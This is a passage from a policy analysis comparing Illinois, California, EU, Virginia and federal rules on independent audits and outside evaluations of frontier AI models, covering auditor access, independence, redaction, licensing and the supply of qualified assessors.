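The developer must show the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of documents it publishes with redactions. It may ban notes and copies, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The auditor can tell readers about such a ban, because its report must describe its methods and the information it reviewed.

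A bigger problem for this candidate is that the act grants access to materials but does not mention the model. A developer could argue that checking compliance doesn't require tests, and refuse to let the non-profit test the model. The non-profit's contract should therefore include the right to do so.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied and explain any material departures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It lists the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor signs it.

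The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with a summary. It may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the cuts where it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted report. Even if they request access, the act entitles them only to a version "with redactions", so they may never see the full text unless an investigation uncovers it. The auditor should therefore insist on the right to say publicly whether the redactions make the developer look better, as METR did in its October review of Anthropic.

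A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The first fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the act covers, and probably no more than the cost of a moderately thorough audit. Only the attorney general can sue, and the act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

### California's designation and register

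Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets auditors apply for an official designation, and AB 1405 will make many of them join a public register.

SB 813 changed greatly as it moved through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. According to the California Assembly, a later version would have set up a commission to write minimum standards and "advanced safety standards". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no immunity, no commission and no duty to hire an auditor. Senator McNerney's office calls it a voluntary and flexible framework.

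California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). It must consider whether applicants have enough technical experts, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. IVOs may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending IVOs that, for example, misrepresent facts in a report or have poor cybersecurity.

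Developers still have a reason to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This may persuade more developers to pay for audits, but it also gives them a reason to prefer auditors whose reports would help their lawyers.

From 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors submit their certifications, their audit procedures and a self-description of up to 500 words. The agency does not test the auditors, and it must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

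Registered auditors must turn down work if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't evaluate anything they helped design. Nobody on the audit team may discuss a job with the auditee during the audit, or have held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. Auditors must name important gaps in access in their reports and keep their evidence for ten years. The report goes to the auditee, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

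Unlike other auditors, licensed accounting firms count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

An audit done only for Illinois is probably not a covered audit in California, since auditors state on the registration form which California laws they work under. But California also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor that checks one framework for both states would probably have to register in California.

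### Europe's criteria for outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

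Companies that sign the code agree that outside evaluators will test their models for these risks. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and good information security. The code's examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams include a relevant doctorate, three years of relevant work, and having designed a widely used test.

Under the European rules, outside evaluators must also have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. SB 813 has nearly the same wording but leaves out "financial", and requires only that financial relationships don't affect an IVO's judgement. A specialist that gets half its income from one developer would probably fail the European test but might pass the Californian one.

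European evaluators have much clearer rights than auditors in Illinois. The EU code gives them adequate access to the model, which can include its reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. The developer can't store or analyse the tests without the evaluators' permission. The developer includes any available outside reports in the file it sends to the EU's AI Office, but the evaluators control their publication.

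A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to an earlier model that the developer judged safe, and scores no higher on relevant tests. The second is when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 working days. The developer decides who is qualified, so it could set requirements in the call that nobody can meet. It would then have to account for the extra uncertainty when making its own decision about the risk, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had.

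### How the candidate fares

| Rules | The accounting firm as auditor | The non-profit as tester |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably allowed, unless consulting is a "financial interest" | No rule on subcontractors' ties |
| California SB 813 | Can apply, but the agency would look at its conflicts | Can apply, but free model use might count as dependence |
| California AB 1405 | Allowed if it follows the accountants' code | May have to register, and free model use might bar it |
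| EU code | Lacks the expertise to evaluate models itself | Qualified, unless a tenth of its budget counts as dependence |

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly rule the firm out. Accountants usually apply the term to shares and loans and treat consulting as a separate problem, so the $3 million contract probably doesn't count. But a court might decide that anyone with $3 million at stake has a financial interest.

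The act also doesn't explicitly bar a firm from auditing its own work. The words "independent audit" and the reference to auditing standards might keep the firm from judging the release procedure it helped design, but the developer could dispute this. Readers might not learn about the firm's consulting, because the report must list the conflicts of the people who did the audit, but it is unclear whether it must also list the firm's.

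Hiring the non-profit helps the firm qualify in Illinois, where contracting with experts is one way to show competence. But the act requires experience of contracting with such experts, and a firm that has never worked with them before may not have enough.

AB 1405 produces the oddest result, because it could disqualify the non-profit and leave the firm eligible, though the firm has six times as much money at stake. The accountants' code, which the firm can rely on, also treats reviewing one's own work as a threat to independence. The firm would therefore probably have to leave the release procedure to someone else, but it might still keep the rest of the audit and its finance consulting. The non-profit can't rely on that code. If its tests of the developer's filters are part of a covered audit, it may have to register and meet California's full list of requirements, and its free model use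 could disqualify it.

There is some justification for this, because $3 million is a tiny share of a large accounting firm's income, while $500,000 is a tenth of the non-profit's budget. However, the firm's audit partner may depend on the developer much more than the firm does. California's agency can adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, but an accounting firm that follows its own profession's standards is exempt from these too.

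SB 813 has a different gap because it designates auditors in general rather than for a particular client, and an auditor that is independent of one developer may be closely tied to another. The agency should make IVOs declare their ties again before each assessment.

Under the European code, the developer would appoint the non-profit directly. Free use of the model for the evaluation shouldn't count against the non-profit, because the code requires developers to give some outside evaluators free access. Its free use of the model for unrelated research is harder to defend.

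Under the conflict-of-interest terms recommended earlier, the firm could not lead this audit, because it sold other services to the developer within the past two years. The developer could hire an accounting firm that has no consulting contract with it, and the non-profit could start paying for its research use. None of the four sets of rules clearly requires both changes.

### Whether the audit judges safety

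An Illinois audit covers only the section of the act that requires the developer to publish and follow a framework on ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses those thresholds. For example, a developer could count a model as dangerous only if it can attack a bank's network entirely by itself. A model that does nine-tenths of the work for a novice would then fall below the threshold, and the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

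The act also imposes fines on developers that break their own frameworks. The fines give a developer's commitments some legal force, but they make precise commitments riskier for the developer than vague ones. An auditor should therefore list the commitments that were too vague to check, even though the act doesn't require this.

The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. If a developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the auditor may need test results to judge whether the claim is false. This is the firm's best argument for letting the non-profit test the model. The developer has a defence if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor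 should also ask what evidence the developer had at the time.

The audit doesn't clearly cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section of the law. The auditor would check that the developer has a procedure for identifying incidents, but might not check whether the developer reported them to the state within the required 72 hours. The contract should require this check, because late or missing reports are easy to find if the auditor can compare the developer's logs with its reports to the state.

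Under the European code, outsiders test the model itself, which comes closer to judging safety, but the developer still defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. California's IVOs must have expertise in assessing "the risks posed by" a model, so they could judge safety directly if developers hired them to do so.

### What the developer still controls

All these rules let the developer choose its assessor, and Illinois doesn't make a developer disclose that it has dismissed one. If the accounting firm shared a critical draft and the developer ended the contract before the final report, the 30-day publication period would never begin. The developer could then look for a second auditor, much as prosecutors say Vale did before the Brumadinho collapse. Illinois could make this harder by requiring developers to tell the state whom they have hired as soon as they sign a contract.

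The rules also do not require a practical test of competence. In Illinois, the developer judges its auditor's competence first, and the attorney general would probably examine it only after something had gone wrong. California's register relies on what auditors write about themselves. The European rules rely largely on qualifications and experience.

California can fix this without a new law. SB 813 leaves the criteria for IVOs open, so the agency could add a seeded-fault test to them before the 2028 deadline. The working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Those engineers could help make the test realistic, but they shouldn't see the test cases, since their employers will hire the auditors who pass.

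The largest gap is the lack of inspection of finished audits. Illinois gives no official the job of inspecting them, but it charges developers for the cost of administering the act. If legislators added inspection to the act, the same charge could pay for a body modelled on the PCAOB. California depends on complaints. An auditor's own staff are the people most likely to know about a bad audit, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they report it. The ten-year rule on keeping evidence would also let inspectors re-examine old audits.

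The EU's AI Office can ask developers for a larger random sample of what a model did in its tests, which is useful if the office has enough staff to read it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said that the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff.

### Virginia and Congress

In Virginia, HB 797 and its companion, the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*, require a legislative commission to study independent verification organisations and report by 1 November 2026. If the commission favours using them, it must also consider whether the state could license them. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process works as intended.

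Federal legislation was still stalled in September, according to MLex (2026), which expected other states to follow California's example in 2027. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If Congress requires outside audits, Illinois could accept them in place of its own, but only if the federal requirements are at least roughly as strict.

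Congress would also have to decide whether evaluators need a licence. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which would not require one. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Without licensing, the developer usually decides whether an evaluator is good enough, and it has an interest in the answer. But a licence based on qualifications and paperwork could be worse if it kept out small specialists and let in large firms that can't test a model. Licensing makes more sense once a regulator has a practical test to base it on. Until then, the regulator could license evaluators provisionally and for one subject at a time.

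### Standards, a profession and enough people

Critics such as NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, object that AI auditing has no recognised standards or profession. The Business Software Alliance, another industry group, opposed an earlier version of California's register in its letter *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

Standards for auditing AI are lacking, and the new laws partly allow for this. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Transparency Coalition, which supports the laws, describes a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST as the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. That description leaves out the ISO/IEC standards for AI management and its auditors, but neither these nor the NIST framework covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

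Supporters can reply that a legal requirement creates both the standards and the profession, because few people train for work that nobody has to buy. Financial auditing gives this some support. In 1941 the SEC began to require auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", the phrase Illinois uses, but American accountants did not adopt their first list of those standards until 1948.

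But those accountants already had licences, training and decades of practice, and they still took seven years to agree on their standards. Illinois has left about 18 months between the signing of its act and the first audits. Requiring audits can also create a market for poor ones, as New York City's law on hiring software did. The early Illinois reports will probably vary a great deal, and "substantially complied" may mean different things from different auditors.

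Brundage and colleagues put the number of full-time assessors at a few hundred. The European code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 developers would fall under its safety chapter. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that 15 developers each release two models a year, and that a team of four spends 20 working days testing each model for each of the four named risks. That makes 9,600 days of work (15 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 20), or about 44 people working full-time. If ten developers also needed an Illinois audit, at about two person-years each, the total would rise to 64.

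A few hundred people could do the audits these laws require, so the shortage of assessors is a weak argument against those audits. It is a stronger argument against immediately demanding the highest assurance levels from every developer, since those take years of work and several audit teams. Fewer people would be available for any given audit, though, because many already have full-time research or evaluation work, some have ties that rule them out, and an expert on cyberattacks can't fill in for one on biological weapons.

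Independent assessors may therefore run short first in biology. If only three teams could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and two of them depended on the developer for money or research access, the developer would have one independent team to hire, and that team could be busy for months. The European code would let the developer go ahead without an outside evaluation if its search failed, but the developer should have to publish the advertisement, the number of applicants and its reason for rejecting each one.
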